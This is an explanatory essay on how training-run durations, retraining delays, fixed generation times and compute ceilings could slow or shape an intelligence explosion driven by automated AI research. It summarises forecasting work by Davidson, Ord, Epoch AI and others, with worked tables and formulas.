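Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier runs could last a year by about 2029, with a 90 percent interval from 2026 to 2036. If the run that produced the first fully automated researcher took longer than 100 days, the spreadsheet's 16 months would be too short.

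Laboratories choose long runs partly because methods improve slowly. At recent rates of improvement, the longest run worth doing was 8.6 months, but if software doubled every month, it would be about six weeks. A laboratory that expected this acceleration would want shorter runs, and the 30-day spreadsheet might describe it better than the 100-day one. A laboratory already three months into a long run when research accelerated would have a harder choice.

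Shortening a run also has to be technically possible. Davidson assumes that laboratories can divide training among enough chips, and warns that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is hard to divide this way, because each round of attempts has to finish before the next can start.

The simple analysis also treats research and training as sequential, although a laboratory can do both at once. Suppose each model needs 12 months of research and three months of training. A team that does these in sequence finishes a model every 15 months, but if it researches the next model while training the current one, it can finish one every 12 months. This overlap doesn't shorten the time an individual method takes to reach a finished model, though. A pretraining method discovered just after a three-month run begins must usually wait for that run to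 finish and then go through another, which takes six months in total.

Neither analysis includes improvements that need no new pretraining run, such as better prompts, better use of tools, more efficient ways to run a model and perhaps fine-tuning. These would take effect almost at once, as new post-training did in the first reasoning models. Davidson thinks large improvements of this kind could allow an explosion in less than ten months even if training runs stayed long. How much retraining slows progress depends on what share of progress can happen without it, which neither analysis estimates.

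In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put the rule about the extra doubling into a larger simulation. They ran it many times with randomly chosen settings and counted how often AI made as much progress in a short time as it would in many years at recent rates.

| Outcome | With retraining | Without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within one year | 57% | 56% |
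| At least 10 years of progress within one year | 19% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress within four months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years of progress within four months | 14% | 12% |

Retraining made almost no difference, but the simulation was unlikely to show a large one. It uses the simple analysis's assumption that training time falls as progress speeds up, and its starting pace already accounts for the time spent on training. Progress also speeds up only gradually in many of the runs. At the simulation's median settings, software must double about 20 times before the pace doubles, or 21 times with retraining.

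The same rule makes slowdowns more gradual, because laboratories can train for longer when progress slows. This may be why some outcomes were slightly more common with retraining than without it. The simulation therefore gives little reason to doubt the spreadsheet's longer delays in a sudden takeover.

### When runs can't get any shorter

If each doubling of the pace halves the training time, a 100-day run has to shrink to about three days after five doublings, and at some point it can't shrink further. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time and argues that it largely determines what kind of intelligence explosion is possible.

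Ord describes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into four years. If a doubling can never take less than three months, there are only five in the first four years, for a 32-fold gain, and four a year after that.

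Even if the time per generation is fixed, progress can still accelerate if each generation brings a larger improvement than the last. But it can't become infinite by a particular date, because only a limited number of generations fit into any period. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum. Any further acceleration would then have to come from larger gains per model rather than more frequent models, so public progress might look more like a series of steps.

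*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical version, meant as an illustration and not a forecast. In its model, research at any moment depends on the AI that existed D months earlier. The strength of the loop is r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the paper uses an estimate of 1.386. With no delay, software becomes infinite in about 17 months. With any fixed delay it never does, but in the long run its logarithm still grows by a factor of r every D months. For a three-month delay, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months.

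Suppose a laboratory following that long-run pattern releases a model every three months. If one release brings a 2x gain, the next four bring about 2.6x, 3.8x, 6.3x and 13x. With the delay, progress no longer becomes infinite, but each release still brings a larger gain than the one before.

The same study also compares the effects of small and large ideas when there is no delay. If each idea improves software by 1 percent, software becomes infinite after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90 percent of cases. If each idea improves it tenfold, the range is 6.9 to 57 months. A nine-month wait before the public saw the results would move both ranges nine months later without narrowing either.

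Faster research also helps less and less when the delay is fixed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an approximate rate at which a small acceleration builds on itself:

λ ≈ vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

Here v is the speed of research, σ measures how quickly further improvements get harder, R is the strength of the feedback and τ is the delay. Research accelerates only if R is above 1, and the delay affects how quickly the acceleration appears. Suppose R is 1.5 and the delay is three months.

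| Speed of research (vσ, per year) | Rate at which acceleration builds (λ, per year) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.30 |

The first tenfold increase in research speed almost triples the rate, while the second raises it by only about a quarter. The rate can't exceed (R − 1)/(Rτ), which is 1.33 here, however fast the research is. Raising the rate above that limit requires a shorter delay or stronger feedback.

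### Algorithms that must wait for compute

Retraining holds an improvement back for a certain time. A shortage of compute can hold it back indefinitely. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models of an AI's capability, C. In the usual one,

C = A·T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. A tenfold better algorithm then makes the AI ten times more capable at any scale. The other model is an extreme case of methods that need scale:

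C = min(A, T)·T

Here, better algorithms help only up to the level of compute available. If T stops growing, capability can't rise above T², however good the algorithms become.

Suppose compute starts at 100 units and grows fivefold a year. A discovery raises algorithm quality from 10 to 1,000, a 100x improvement.

| Time after the discovery | Compute | Capability, usual model | Capability, with the ceiling |
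|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| At once | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 12 months | 500 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 17 months | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 24 months | 2,500 | 2,500,000 | 2,500,000 |

In the usual model, the 100x gain arrives immediately. With the ceiling, 10x arrives immediately and the remaining 10x arrives over the next 17 months. If the laboratory releases a model every six months, the discovery contributes 10x to the first model, 2.2x to each of the next two and 2x to the fourth. The ceiling therefore spreads out the gain without reducing the total, even with no testing delay.

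Adding a testing delay makes this progress less smooth. After nine months, compute has grown to about 334, so the first model to use the discovery gains 33x from it instead of 10x, which leaves only 3x for later models.

The ceiling also matters for Davidson's software explosion, in which computing power stays fixed. Retraining delays the explosion by some months, but a strict ceiling would stop it at T². Epoch AI raises the same concern about scale-dependent methods and notes that some earlier analyses of a software explosion left it out.

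Davidson and Houlden allow for a milder version, suggesting that researchers have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware, which they could not do if hardware stayed fixed. To adjust for this, they compared two estimates of how quickly image recognition became more efficient. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore reduced their estimate of r from 3 to about 1.7. A later adjustment, for improvements getting harder to find, lowered it to 1.2, just above the value of 1 at which progress stops accelerating.

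The ceiling may also result partly from what laboratories have chosen to work on. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company whose compute is growing quickly has good reason to look for methods that suit large runs, but little reason to look for methods that need far more compute than it has, since it couldn't test them anyway. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Rapid progress on fixed compute might then still be possible, but it could slow down while researchers changed direction.
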